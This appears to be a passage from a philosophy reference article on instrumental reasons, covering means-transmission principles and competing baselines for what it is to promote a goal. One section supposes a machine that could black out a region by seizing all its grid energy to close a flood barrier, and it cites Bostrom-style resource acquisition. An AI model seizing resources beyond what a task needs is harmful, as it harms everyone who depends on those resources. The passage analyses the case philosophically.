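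Liberal Transmission drops the restriction to undefeated reasons and applies to single actions as well as whole plans. In the version that Kiesewetter and Gertken discuss, if an agent has a final reason to do E, and M is a means for her to do E, then she has a reason to do M. Deliberately not doing something can also count as a means. The instrumental reason disappears once she has done E, because nothing can help her do it any longer.

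Other principles apply to sufficient means, which guarantee the end if the agent takes them. The version for "ought" is too strong. Suppose I ought to take a job in Alaska, and I could fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. Flying is sufficient, but it would cost more than I would earn, so it is false that I ought to fly. The weaker version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Weak Reasons Sufficiency, says that if one has a reason to do E, and M is a sufficient means to doing E, then that is some reason to do M. This seems harmless in the Alaska case, because I can have some reason to fly and a better reason not to.

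But sufficient means can be superfluous. Suppose a doctor is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which will relieve her pain. If the doctor also gave Drug 2, it would neutralise Drug 1 and then combine with it to form a third drug, which would relieve the pain instead. Giving Drug 2 would help to cause the relief, but the patient would be just as comfortable without it. Even the slightest drawback to giving Drug 2 seems enough to decide against it, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a weak reason that is outweighed. Kolodny's principle therefore requires that a means help "nonsuperfluously". Necessary means can't be superfluous, since the agent would not achieve the end without them.

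### Applying a principle twice

Applying these principles repeatedly is natural, since a means often requires further means, but it can lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose you have a final reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present would make him happy, so you have a reason to buy one. You could buy it with money stolen from him, so you have a reason to steal his money. One way of stealing his money is to kill him first, so your reason to make him happy has given you a reason to kill him.

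Liberal Transmission avoids this because it starts only from final reasons. Your reason to steal the money is supposed to come from your reason to buy the present, but that reason is itself instrumental, so the principle doesn't pass it on to stealing. The principle would give you a reason to kill your friend only if killing him were a means of making him happy, which it isn't.

In an example from the philosopher Ryan Millsap, Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He therefore has a reason to bake a loaf, and baking a giant loaf is a sufficient means of doing that. But a giant loaf would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Kenny's supposed reason to bake the giant loaf comes from his reason to make the display, which the giant loaf would ruin.

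Another of Millsap's arguments shows that Weak Reasons Necessity and Weak Reasons Sufficiency can together imply that if there is a reason for anything, there is a reason for everything. Let E be something there is a reason to do, such as posting a letter, and let F be anything else, such as burning down the post office. The argument has five steps:

1. There is a reason to do E.
2. Doing (E or F) is a necessary means to doing E, because nobody can do E without doing (E or F).
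3. So, by Weak Reasons Necessity, there is a reason to do (E or F).
4. Doing F is a sufficient means to doing (E or F).
5. So, by Weak Reasons Sufficiency, there is a reason to do F.

Restricting both principles to final reasons blocks both arguments. The reason to do (E or F) is instrumental, so it can't yield a reason to do F. Kolodny's principle has a clause for the same purpose, which prevents the principle from being applied to reasons it has produced. One could also object to step 2 by denying that doing (E or F) is a means to doing E, on the view that posting-or-burning a letter is not a means of posting it. But this objection doesn't help with the giant loaf, since baking a loaf is a means of making the display.

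This restriction has few drawbacks. The woman in the dentist example still has a reason to telephone, because telephoning helps her avoid toothache. Reasons can pass down a long chain of means as long as each link serves the end at the top. An argument that money is useful for getting power, and power for getting more money, therefore doesn't yet show that there is a reason to get either.

### Too many reasons

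Some actions serve a final end, yet there seems to be no reason to do them. Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache who could either take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would immediately kill the president and hundreds of thousands of other people. The missile would end the headache, so Liberal Transmission implies that the president has a reason to launch it. It also implies that if you have promised a friend a surprise for his birthday, you have a reason to cut off your hand and give it to him.

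Restricting the principle to undefeated reasons or sufficient means would not help, because nothing defeats the president's reason to get rid of the headache, and the missile is certain to work.

Perhaps the end is misdescribed, and the president has no final reason to avoid pain, only a final reason to avoid it in ways that don't impose needless burdens on anyone. Launching the missile would not be a means to that end. But the same problem arises for every end and for any means that is nearly useless, wildly inefficient or otherwise objectionable. To exclude all such means, we would have to write a long qualification into every final reason. Kiesewetter and Gertken think this is artificial and conflicts with what we ordinarily say we have reason to do.

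Defenders of Liberal Transmission more often accept that the president has a reason to launch the missile. They argue that a reason can be so heavily outweighed that it sounds like no reason, as in Schroeder's example of eating a car. On their view, telling the president that there is a reason to launch the missile would be true but misleading.

Kiesewetter and Gertken reply with an example about paintings. You can save either a thousand valuable paintings from destruction or one other. The reasons for saving the thousand massively outweigh the reason for saving the one, but it isn't odd to say that there is a reason to save the one. So something other than being massively outweighed must explain the oddness in the missile case.

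Schroeder could answer that the reason to save a single painting is substantial, whereas the reason to relieve a mild headache is slight. But nobody finds it odd to say that the headache is a reason to take a pill. If the same slight reason also supports using the missile, it is hard to see why its slightness should make us fail to notice it there. He would have to make the further claim that a reason loses much of its strength when it passes to a terrible means.

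The second, more direct reply is that if the trouble is only that "there is a reason" suggests a reason of some importance, a speaker can cancel the suggestion. Suppose everyone in the conversation agrees that even the most trivial reason counts, and then someone asks whether the headache is a reason to launch the missile. Kiesewetter and Gertken still find it highly counterintuitive to say yes. They regard this as a considerable drawback of Liberal Transmission, but not a refutation. That seems about right, since a defender can always say that intuitions about such tiny reasons are unreliable, even when people have been careful.

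### Best means, good means and some means or other

Rejecting Liberal Transmission leaves a gap, because people do seem to have reasons to take means that are not strictly necessary. Kiesewetter and Gertken propose three principles to fill it:

- **Best Means Transmission:** if an agent has a final reason to do E, and M is a necessary part of every optimal sufficient means to doing E, then the agent has a reason to do M.
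- **Optimal Means Transmission:** if an agent has a final reason to do E, and M is a necessary part of an optimal sufficient means to doing E, then the agent has a reason to do M.
- **Generic Instrumental Reason:** if an agent has a final reason to do E, then the agent has a reason to take means to doing E.

They do not define "optimal", but they say that a good means is effective, does not waste the agent's time and effort, and leaves the agent able to act on other final reasons. A slower method can therefore be better overall than a quicker one that would rule out something else worth doing, and the missile is not a good means by this standard, however quickly it works.

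The first two principles differ only when there is more than one optimal means. If the bus and the train are equally good ways to get to Oxford, and better than all the others, Optimal Means Transmission gives you a reason to take the bus and a reason to take the train. Best Means Transmission gives you neither reason, but it gives you a reason to leave the house, since both plans involve that.

Generic Instrumental Reason is less familiar. It gives you a reason to take some means or other, without giving you a reason to take any particular one. Even if taking the bus is one way of doing that, you can infer a reason to take the bus only if reasons pass from doing something to every way of doing it. That assumption is close to what Liberal Transmission asserts and its critics deny.

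The generic principle has to account for a lot, because people sometimes seem to have a reason for a means that is far from the best. Suppose someone needs rescuing from an island. You could take a boat or swim for several exhausting hours. Swimming is a poor plan, but you surely have more reason to swim than to do nothing, which seems to imply that you have some reason to swim.

Kiesewetter and Gertken deny that having more reason to do one thing than another implies having a reason to do it. "More reason" often means that one option is preferable in view of all the reasons for and against both. You have more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, but it doesn't follow that you have any reason to touch your nose. Similarly, your reason to take some means of rescue or other is a reason against doing nothing, and it is stronger than your reasons against a long swim. That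 makes swimming preferable to doing nothing, even if you have no reason specifically for swimming.

Another argument for Liberal Transmission is that a person who knowingly takes a means to a worthwhile end is acting for a reason, so if she has made no mistake about the facts, it seems there must be a reason for what she is doing. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer with Buridan's ass, the legendary donkey that starved between two equally attractive piles of hay. The ass had decisive reason to eat a pile of hay, but no decisive reason to eat the left one or the right one. It could still have eaten the left one for the reason that this was a way of doing what it had decisive reason to do. In the same way, someone can act for a reason in taking a particular means as long as she has a reason to take some means or other. The president who launches a missile to cure a headache also acts for a reason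 in this sense, which is much easier to accept than the claim that there is a reason to launch it.

These answers remove the need for Liberal Transmission, but the generic principle fits poorly with Schroeder's example of the two brands of milk, where there seems to be a reason to buy each. Optimal Means Transmission allows a reason to buy each if the brands are equally good and nothing else is better. If brand B is slightly worse, it allows only a reason to buy brand A, though many people would probably say there is still some reason to buy brand B.

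### One unit of energy or all of it

None of these philosophers applies the principles to a machine that needs energy, so the verdicts below are inferences from what they say. Suppose there is a final reason for a machine to protect the people of a town from a flood. It can do so only by closing a barrier, which takes one unit of energy. The regional grid has a hundred units. The machine could buy one unit from either of two suppliers on the same terms, or seize all hundred and black out the region. It will close the barrier as soon as it has the energy, and extra energy would not make the barrier more likely to hold.

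| Principle | Reason for some energy | Reason to seize all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and Strong Reasons Necessity | Yes, to get at least one unit | No |
| Facilitative principle (Raz) | Yes, to carry out either plan to buy a unit | Yes, to carry out that plan instead |
| Weak Reasons Sufficiency and Liberal Transmission | Yes, to buy a unit from either supplier | Yes |
| Best Means Transmission | Yes, to buy a unit | No |
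| Optimal Means Transmission | Yes, to buy from the first supplier and to buy from the second | No |
| Generic Instrumental Reason | Only a reason to take some means or other of protecting the town | No reason specifically for this |

Under the necessary-means principles, the machine has a reason to get at least one unit. Seizing the whole grid is one way to do that, but concluding that the machine has a reason to seize the grid requires a second principle, about sufficient means. This inference has the same form as the one from having a reason to bake a loaf to having a reason to bake a giant one.

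The facilitative principle and Liberal Transmission give the machine a reason to seize everything, because seizing everything would get the barrier closed. Kolodny's principle would too, since it requires only that some part of an action help. But only getting the first unit helps. If the machine had already bought that unit, taking the other ninety-nine would do nothing for the town, and even Liberal Transmission would provide no reason to take them. The machine's reason to seize the grid is just its reason to get one unit, which seizing the grid would also satisfy.

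This reason also seems unlikely to affect what the machine ought to do. The machine could ignore it and buy a unit without losing anything, so it is what Kiesewetter calls an optional reason. If he is right that only non-optional reasons bear on what one ought to do, this reason does not affect whether the machine ought to black out the region.

These verdicts assume that extra energy is useless. If the barrier might fail and need closing again, the best plan could include a reserve, and under Best Means Transmission the machine would then have a reason to get more than one unit. How much more would depend on how likely the failure was and on who else needed the energy. For some ends, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more energy would always be useful. If there were a final reason to pursue that end, taking the whole grid might be necessary for it, and under Weak Reasons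 Necessity the machine would then have a reason to take the grid.

The stricter principles also don't imply that a machine guided by its reasons would leave the grid alone. If it blacked out the region to close the barrier, it would be doing something it had reason to do, namely taking some means or other of protecting the town. Kiesewetter and Gertken would therefore have to say that it was acting for a reason, like the president with the headache. The harm to everyone else on the grid is what would count against the blackout, but it would affect the machine's choice only if the machine were sensitive to it.

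## What it takes to promote a goal

Promotionalism needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Most philosophers who have tried to give one start from the idea that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely that the agent will achieve it. Sharadin states the general formula. An action *A* promotes a goal *G* if and only if

*pr*(*G* | *A*) > *B*,

where *pr*(*G* | *A*) is the probability that the agent achieves the goal given that she does *A*, and *B* is the baseline, the probability that the action must exceed.

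Suppose an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Then opening an umbrella in the rain promotes the goal of staying dry, but opening it under a canopy does not, because a person there would stay just as dry by doing nothing. These verdicts seem right, but using inaction as the baseline gives strange results in other cases, and philosophers have proposed several other baselines.

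The formula needs a restriction whatever the baseline. Kolodny describes a boxer who has a "tell", a small movement he makes whenever he is about to throw a punch. He is more likely to land a punch given that he makes the movement, but the movement is a sign of the punch and not a means of landing it. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, therefore requires that the goal be more probable at least partly because of the action.

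It is also unclear what kind of probability the formula should use. Behrends and DiPaolo (2016), in *Probabilistic promotion revisited*, consider three answers and find none satisfactory. If the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief, then the woman who mistakes petrol for gin promotes her goal by mixing the petrol with tonic. Objective chances avoid this result. But if the world is deterministic, and determinism means that every chance is either 0 or 1, no action ever raises the chance of anything. Most writers on promotion set this problem aside and use cases with stated probabilities, which are enough to test the baselines.

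### Doing nothing

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder suggested comparing an action with doing nothing, so that it promotes the goal if

*pr*(*G* | *A*) > *pr*(*G* | the agent does nothing).

On this account, doing nothing can never promote a goal, because it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Yet doing nothing is sometimes the best way to get what one wants. Sharadin imagines that Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it if he does nothing further, but the department will reject him if he does anything else, such as asking how his application is going. Doing nothing is then the only way for Artie to promote his goal, but Schroeder's baseline implies that it doesn't promote it.

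Behrends and DiPaolo (2011) had made the same objection in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, using a more artificial case. In it, a man called Black has arranged things so that Austin will get what he wants only if he does nothing at a certain moment.

Schroeder could perhaps accept that Artie has no reason to do nothing. Elson points out in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* that a theory can include reasons against actions as well as reasons for them. Artie would have a reason against everything else he could do, so he would still have most reason to do nothing. This partly fits ordinary speech, since we would more naturally say that Artie avoids spoiling his chances than that he promotes his goal. But Elson doesn't think it is good enough for a theory of reasons. If someone offers you £1,000 to do nothing for ten minutes, the offer seems to be a reason to do nothing, not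 merely a reason against everything else.

Schroeder also describes his baseline as the status quo. This runs into a similar difficulty, because carrying on as before is then the baseline and can't raise a goal's probability above it. Bedke objects that people are sometimes already taking the best means to their ends and should continue.

Behrends and DiPaolo's other case against Schroeder is less convincing. Julie can get what she wants by pushing a button. She doesn't know that Black will make sure she gets it even if she doesn't push it. She pushes the button, and it works. Her action guarantees the result, but it would have been just as certain if she had done nothing, so on Schroeder's account she has not promoted her goal. Behrends and DiPaolo think that she has, and that Black makes no difference because he never does anything.

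Their view fits what Eden Lin calls the Sufficiency Principle, on which an action promotes a goal if it causes the agent to achieve it. According to a blog post, *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015), Lin attributes this principle to many of the philosophers in the debate. Lin rejects it. Suppose the button gives whoever pushes it a mild electric shock. Even a very mild shock seems to settle the matter against pushing, which suggests that there was no reason to push the button in the first place. The doctor who could give a superfluous second drug is in the same position. Bedke is not convinced, because Julie's goal might give her equally strong reasons to push the button and to do nothing, in which case even a mild shock would be enough to decide against pushing. But this reply oddly implies that a goal gives reasons for actions that make no difference to whether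 it is achieved. In Elson's example, Smith will be dead by the end of the century whatever you do, and Elson finds it obvious that shooting him would not promote his being dead by then.

### Not doing the action

Stephen Finlay proposed a different comparison in 2006. An action promotes a goal if the agent is more likely to achieve it by doing the action than she would be if she did not do it:

*pr*(*G* | *A*) > *pr*(*G* | not *A*).

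Artie can now promote his goal by doing nothing, because he would lose the job if he did anything else. But suppose the rules are less strict, and Artie can write to the department chair, the dean or the college president. The chair or the dean will give him the job, but the president will not. Artie writes to the chair, and otherwise he would have written to the dean. He was certain to get the job either way, so on Finlay's account writing to the chair does not promote his goal. Sharadin thinks this is clearly wrong, since writing to the chair guarantees that Artie gets the job.

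This case has the same structure as one from Behrends and DiPaolo that has dominated the debate. Debbie has three buttons. Buttons A and B would each give her what she wants, and button C would not. She pushes A, and if she hadn't, she would have pushed B. Unlike Julie, Debbie could have failed to get what she wanted, by pushing C, so it is harder to deny that she promoted her goal by pushing A.

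Another problem is that Finlay's baseline can change from one action to the next. Bedke imagines someone who wants to finish a paper and has a .75 chance of finishing it at home, .75 at the coffee shop, .5 in the park and .25 at the cinema. He will go to the coffee shop. If he didn't, he would go to the cinema, so going to the coffee shop raises his chances from .25 to .75. But if he didn't stay at home, he would go to the coffee shop, so staying at home leaves his chances at .75. Finlay's account therefore counts going to the coffee shop as an excellent means and staying at home as no means at all, although they are equally good ways of finishing the paper.

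The account could compare an action with the average of all its alternatives, instead of with the one the agent would actually have chosen, but then improving the best option can stop another action from counting as a means. Suppose the writer can only go to the park, go to the cinema or stay at home, and his chances of finishing the paper are .5, .25 and .74 respectively. The average for the cinema and home is .495, so going to the park is a means of finishing the paper. If his chances at home rise to .75, the average rises to .5 and going to the park is no longer a means.

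Averages also depend on how finely we divide up the options. In Elson's raffle, Rhys can buy anywhere from none to all of the 500 tickets. If we average over all these options, his chance of winning is .5, so he promotes the goal of winning only if he buys at least 251.

### The probability beforehand

Lin's own proposal, which he calls Simple Probabilistic Promotion, compares the same probability at two times. An action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than it was before the agent acted. If *t*₁ is a time just before the action and *t*₂ a time just after it, the action must cause it to be true that

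*pr*(*G* at *t*₂) > *pr*(*G* at *t*₁).

This sounds like what people ordinarily mean by improving their chances. The difficulty is that the probability beforehand already takes account of what the agent is likely to do. Sharadin shows how this goes wrong with a sequel in which Artie has got the job and wants tenure. He is about to adopt one of three plans:

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
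|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 |
| Never publish | .02 | .001 |

To find his chance of tenure before he chooses, we multiply the two probabilities for each plan and add the results:

(.88 × .95) + (.10 × .75) + (.02 × .001) = .836 + .075 + .00002 ≈ .911.

If Artie decides to publish regularly, his chance of getting tenure rises from .911 to .95, so he promotes his goal. If he decides to publish sporadically, his chance falls to .75, so on Lin's account he harms his goal. Sharadin finds this absurd because, although publishing regularly would be better, publishing sporadically gives Artie a three-in-four chance of tenure, and never publishing gives him almost none.

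The result also depends on Artie's character. Suppose he is lazy, and his probabilities of following the three plans are .10, .10 and .80. His chance of tenure beforehand is then only about .171, so publishing sporadically promotes his goal substantially, even though neither the tenure committee nor the value of publishing has changed. Elson calls baselines like this disposition-sensitive and argues that how likely someone is to do something is irrelevant to whether there is reason for her to do it.

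Suppose Debbie has only two buttons, one that gives her what she wants and one that doesn't, and she is certain to push the right one. The probability that she will get what she wants is already 1, and pushing the button can't raise it, so on Lin's account she has no reason to push it. If there were the slightest chance of her pushing the wrong button, she would have a reason to push the right one. So on this account we could never explain why someone was certain to do something by saying that she was certain to respond to her reason for doing it, because the certainty that she would do it would remove the reason. Likewise, a machine that was certain to collect resources would have no instrumental reason to collect them.

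Kolodny's more general complaint is that the more likely one is to do something, the less reason one has to do it. Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it is paradoxical. Most people are nearly certain to go on breathing, so the goal of getting married gives them hardly any reason to breathe, but they have plenty of other reasons. This reply works for breathing, which serves almost every goal a person has, but not for Debbie, who may have no other reason to push the button, or for a machine that has only one goal.

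Lin is aware of such cases and would accept the results if the rest of the theory is good enough. He also thinks the original three-button case is underdescribed. If there was some chance that Debbie would push C, then pushing A promoted her goal. If there was none, she was sure to get what she wanted, and pushing A did not promote it. Fischer, in *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, similarly defends probabilistic accounts against objections that rely on goals the agent is certain to achieve. But a goal the agent will achieve whatever she does differs from one she will achieve because of what she is sure to do. It is plausible that nothing promotes the first kind of goal, but much less plausible that nothing promotes the second.

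Coates (2014), in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, tries to keep a baseline of this sort and still hold that Debbie promotes her goal. He thinks Finlay and Schroeder were wrong to look at what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. He instead asks whether the action made the goal more likely than its "antecedent intrinsic likelihood". Suppose God keeps a fair die rolling until it comes up 3. It is certain to come up 3, but Coates holds that the intrinsic probability of a 3 is still one in six, because God's interference is not a property of the die. He likewise sets aside Black's readiness to step in for Julie and Debbie's readiness to push B, so neither woman's intrinsic chance of getting what she wants is 1 until she pushes her button.

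Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, proves that Coates needs some such device. If Debbie pushes A, she gets what she wants. If she doesn't push A, she certainly pushes B and also gets what she wants. Her ordinary probability of success before she acts is therefore

*pr*(A) × 1 + (1 − *pr*(A)) × 1 = 1.

Coates's account then depends entirely on the intrinsic probability, and the intrinsic properties of a goal are much less clear than those of a die. The strength of a desire might be one of them, but strength seems to consist partly in what the desire would make a person do in various circumstances, and Coates wants to exclude such facts. Sharadin also points out that intrinsic probabilities can be 1, as when someone loads a die so that it always comes up 3. A desire to have at least one desire is likewise certain to be satisfied.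 Coates can reply that nothing promotes such a desire. Sharadin puts more weight on desires that can't possibly be satisfied, which he thinks people can promote by making the world fit them better.

### Any probability above zero

A simpler way to stop an agent's habits from affecting the baseline is to set it at zero. An action then promotes a goal if

*pr*(*G* | *A*) > 0.

Bedke and Stegenga attribute this probability condition to Kolodny, who also requires that the action help to bring the goal about. Stegenga shows that the probability condition is not enough on its own. There is a slight probability that someone will assassinate the leader of Kiribati given that Stegenga writes a philosophy paper, but writing the paper is not a means of assassination. Stegenga would also very probably live past midnight if he spent the evening drinking whiskey and then got into a barfight, but doing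 so is not a means of staying alive. In both cases the probability is above zero, and only the requirement that the action help excludes it. Stegenga therefore wonders what the probability condition adds.

Bedke also has a case against the requirement of helping. A rogue state has launched a nuclear warhead, and a defence system has already fired one interceptor, which has a .5 chance of stopping it. You can do one of three things:

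- If you do nothing, the chance of stopping the warhead stays at .5.
- If you fire a second interceptor, the chance rises to .75, because the second has an even chance of hitting if the first misses.
- If you send an electromagnetic pulse, which has a .4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor arrives, the overall chance rises to .7.

It seems that you have most reason to fire the second interceptor. But it has only a .25 chance of helping, because it helps only if the first misses and the second hits, whereas the pulse has a .4 chance. If you go by the chance that an action will help, you should send the pulse, even though that leaves the warhead more likely to get through. Bedke allows that Kolodny may mean "help" broadly enough to avoid this result, but thinks "raising the probability" would then be clearer.

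Setting the baseline at zero has a worse drawback. Suppose a writer has a .9 chance of finishing a paper at home, .5 in the park and .1 at the cinema. Going to the cinema gives him the lowest chance of finishing, but it still counts as a means of finishing because .1 is more than zero. Bedke takes this as a reason to raise the baseline.

### The worst the agent could do

Bedke's solution is to compare every action with the one that would make the goal least probable. If *W* is that action, then *A* is a means to the goal if

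*pr*(*G* | *A*) > *pr*(*G* | *W*).

(On Bedke's theory, the size of the difference also determines how strong the reason is.) Going to the park is then a means of finishing the paper, but going to the cinema is not. This doesn't depend on what the writer is likely to do or how good his best option is.

Elson arrives at the same baseline by a different route, and calls the result Minimal Probabilism. An action promotes a goal if the agent is able to do something else that would make the goal less probable. So every available action promotes the goal except those that make it least probable. Pushing A therefore promotes Debbie's goal if she is able to push C, even if she was certain not to. If C is in a locked glass case, she will get what she wants whatever she does, so pushing A does not promote her goal.

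The proposals give different results in the tenure case. Sharadin gives only the figure for Lin's baseline. The other figures follow from the same probabilities, assuming that doing nothing means never publishing.

| What the action is compared with | Baseline | Regular publication (.95) | Sporadic publication (.75) | No publication (.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (Schroeder) | .001 | Promotes | Promotes | Does not |
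| Not doing the action (Finlay) | .63 for regular, .93 for the others | Promotes | Does not | Does not |
| The probability beforehand (Lin) | .911 | Promotes | Does not | Does not |
| Zero (Kolodny, without the requirement of helping) | 0 | Promotes | Promotes | Promotes |
| The worst option (Bedke, Elson) | .001 | Promotes | Promotes | Does not |

Bedke's baseline does well here, and unlike Schroeder's it can also allow that Artie got his job by doing nothing. But on this baseline, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the agent's other options. Suppose Artie could also send the tenure committee a false confession of plagiarism, which would reduce his chance of tenure to zero. Confessing would be his worst option, so never publishing, with its chance of one in a thousand, would now promote his goal. It is odd that an option Artie has no intention of taking should make never publishing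 a way of pursuing tenure. Bedke admits to being "conflicted" about this feature. Under the zero baseline, which Bedke ranks a close second, whether an action is a means does not depend on what else the agent could do.

What someone has most reason to do also depends on how we describe the options. In another of Bedke's cases, a writer who stays at home may well play video games, so his chance of finishing his paper is .5. If he goes to the park, he will hurt himself and have a .75 chance of finishing the paper in hospital. He therefore has more reason to go to the park than to stay at home. But if we include "stay at home and work on the paper" among his options, he has most reason to do that, because he is then certain to finish. The dispute about Professor Procrastinate raises the same issue, and Bedke does not try to settle which set of options is right for deliberation.

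Elson is more concerned that the baseline makes reasons too easy to come by. Suppose someone has $10,000, and his only goal is to have $20,000 in ten years. He has five options:

| Action | Probability of having $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Invest all the money | .7 |
| Put it in a savings account | .3 |
| Do nothing | .1 |
| Give half to charity | .05 |
| Give all of it to charity | .01 |

Under Minimal Probabilism, giving half the money away promotes the goal of doubling it. Elson accepts this. There is also a reason against giving half away, because other actions would do better. The reason in favour is usually too slight to mention.

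He defends the result partly by arguing that there is no reason to give away all the money, and that there is more reason to give away half than all of it. If there are no reasons against actions, it follows that there is some reason to give away half. This argument relies on the claim that if there is more reason to do one thing than another, there is a reason to do the first, which Kiesewetter and Gertken reject.

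Elson's other argument adds a second goal. Suppose the charity is the man's old college, and he also badly wants his name on its list of donors, so he must give either half or all of the money. He should obviously give half, because that leaves him a better chance of doubling his money. Elson concludes that this better chance counts in favour of giving half. It does count in favour of giving half rather than all, but someone could accept that and still deny that the goal of doubling one's money favours giving half of it away.

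### Doing one thing rather than another

One response to all these difficulties is to stop looking for a single baseline. Justin Snedegar argued in *Contrastive Reasons* that a reason is always a reason to do something out of a set of alternatives. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, make promotion itself contrastive. Using probabilities, they define it like this: doing *A* rather than *C* promotes a goal if and only if

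*pr*(*G* | *A*) > *pr*(*G* | *C*).

Sharadin and Dellsén go on to replace the probability of achieving the goal with a measure of how well the expected outcomes fit it, but they still compare two actions. Snedegar's theory already relies on facts about which of two actions better promotes an objective, and Sharadin and Dellsén suggest that these are just facts about contrastive promotion.

The troublesome cases are now easy. Artie promotes his goal of getting the job at Princeton by doing nothing rather than something. In the case of the three letters, he promotes it by writing to the chair or the dean rather than the president. Writing to the chair rather than the dean rightly doesn't count as promoting it, since the two letters work equally well. However conscientious he is, publishing sporadically rather than never promotes his goal of getting tenure, because it gives him a .75 chance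 instead of a .001 chance. Publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not, because publishing regularly would give him a .95 chance.

These comparisons also stay the same when the options change. If Artie gains the power to make a false confession, it becomes true that never publishing rather than confessing promotes his goal, but this doesn't affect the comparison between never publishing and publishing sporadically.

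Elson can accept all of these comparisons, since he ranks actions in the same way. On his account, an action promotes a goal exactly when it promotes the goal relative to at least one available alternative. He then allows us to leave out the alternative and conclude that the action promotes the goal. The contrastivist considers that conclusion incomplete, because on that view an action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative.

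The view that an action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative has a real drawback, because we constantly talk as if no alternative were needed. People say, for example, that buying a lottery ticket promotes the goal of winning. Sharadin and Dellsén treat such remarks as shorthand for a comparison with an alternative that is clear from the conversation, which is usually not doing the action. Someone who tells Artie that writing to the dean would promote his goal is therefore leaving out a comparison that they both understand.

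The shorthand works well for lottery tickets but badly for Debbie. If she doesn't push A, she will push B, so Sharadin and Dellsén agree that pushing A rather than not pushing A does not promote her goal. If the missing alternative were "not doing the action", it would then be false that Debbie promoted her goal by pushing A, and they criticized Finlay's account for that same result. They could answer that anyone who hears about the three buttons will naturally think of C as the alternative. But then whether the remark is true depends on which button the speakers have in mind, and Elson objects that Debbie plainly promotes her goal, whatever anyone has in mind. Sharadin and Dellsén do not offer a general rule for choosing the alternative.

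Snedegar's theory has another problem. As Elson reports it, an agent has a reason to choose an action from a set only if it would promote some objective better than every other action in the set, and a reason against choosing it if another action in the set would do better. If Artie's only options are publishing sporadically and never publishing, he has a reason to publish sporadically. If we add publishing regularly, he has no reason to publish sporadically and a reason against it. Similarly, on this theory, a man who could buy all 500 raffle tickets has no reason to buy 499 when the set includes everything he could do. Elson thinks this confuses what someone has a reason to do with what he has most reason to do.

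Snedegar accepts the restriction because he doesn't want the same fact and the same objective to give someone a reason both for and against the same action. Elson replies that this can happen. Suppose your only aim is to find strong coffee, and there is weak coffee in the bathroom, fairly strong coffee in the study and very strong coffee in the kitchen. The coffee in the study seems to be a reason to go there, given what is in the bathroom, and a reason not to, given what is in the kitchen. But this example may help the contrastivist more than it helps Elson. We have to mention the other rooms to explain how the coffee can count both ways, and then we need only say that there is a reason to go to the study rather than the bathroom and a reason to go to the kitchen rather than the study.

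If promotion is contrastive, promotionalism needs rewording because it doesn't specify an alternative. The obvious revision is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do one thing rather than another if and only if doing the first rather than the second promotes one of her goals. Sharadin's argument against Bostrom relies on this revision, because the claim that "acquiring resources promotes almost any goal" also leaves out the alternative.

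## Objections to making promotion the test of a reason

Even if everyone agreed on what to compare an action with, whether a fixed baseline or a stated alternative, it could be a mistake to hold that an agent has an instrumental reason for an action exactly when it makes her more likely to achieve one of her goals. People sometimes achieve a goal by doing something that seemed to make success less likely. And nobody can raise the probability of achieving an impossible goal, though there may be ways of getting closer to it.

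### A lucky slice

Bedke considers a golfer, Ann, who wants a hole in one. She slices her tee shot, so that the ball curves off to one side, and it happens to go in. Slicing the ball therefore looks like the means by which she achieved her end, even though it made a hole in one less likely than a clean shot would have.

Bedke asks what exactly the means was. If it was slicing the ball in precisely the way Ann did, then a hole in one was very likely given that action, and on some theories of probability it was certain. But Ann can't slice a ball in precisely that way at will, and Bedke counts an action as a means only if the agent has some control over it. If the means was slicing the ball somehow or other, Ann could do that on purpose, but very few slices go in, so Bedke thinks that action has a much weaker claim to be the cause of the hole in one.

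That last step is not very convincing, because her slice did send the ball into the hole, even if most slices don't. The case is easier to handle if we ask about reasons instead of means. An adviser who knew the wind and the angle of Ann's swing might have known that a slice would go in, and could then have told her to slice, but given those facts, slicing also made a hole in one likely. An adviser who knew only that Ann was about to slice would have had no grounds for recommending it over a clean shot. In both cases, whether there is a reason to slice depends on how likely slicing is to produce a hole in one. The slice raises that probability even on Bedke's own baseline, since Ann would have had no chance if she had left the ball on the tee.

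Bedke allows that someone might find a better counterexample. We would then have to recognise two kinds of means, those that cause an end and those that make it more probable, and perhaps explain separately how much reason each kind inherits from the end. He would weigh that complication against how convincing the example is.

### Signs and means

The boxer with a "tell" presents the opposite difficulty, since his movement is a sign of success but not a means to it. If the movement is an involuntary twitch, Bedke can exclude it because the boxer does not control it. But if the boxer can also make the movement deliberately, it still does nothing for his punches.

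The movement in the boxer example fails both Kolodny's condition, that a means must have some chance of helping, and Bedke's, that it must itself make the end more probable. The example therefore gives us no reason to prefer one condition to the other, though Bedke's warhead example seems to favour his own.

He also has a general argument against adding any requirement, which he calls an "x-factor", to the requirement that an action raise the probability of the end. Alice has two independent ends and must choose between two actions:

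| Action | Effect on the first end | Effect on the second end |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Raises its probability by .5, with the x-factor | Raises its probability by .99, without the x-factor |
| Second action | Raises its probability by .5, with the x-factor | Raises its probability by .5, with the x-factor |

If the x-factor is necessary, the first action is not a means to the second end, so it inherits no reason from that end. Alice then has most reason to choose the second action, even though the first serves one end just as well and the other far better. Bedke thinks this must be wrong if the ends are what ultimately matter.

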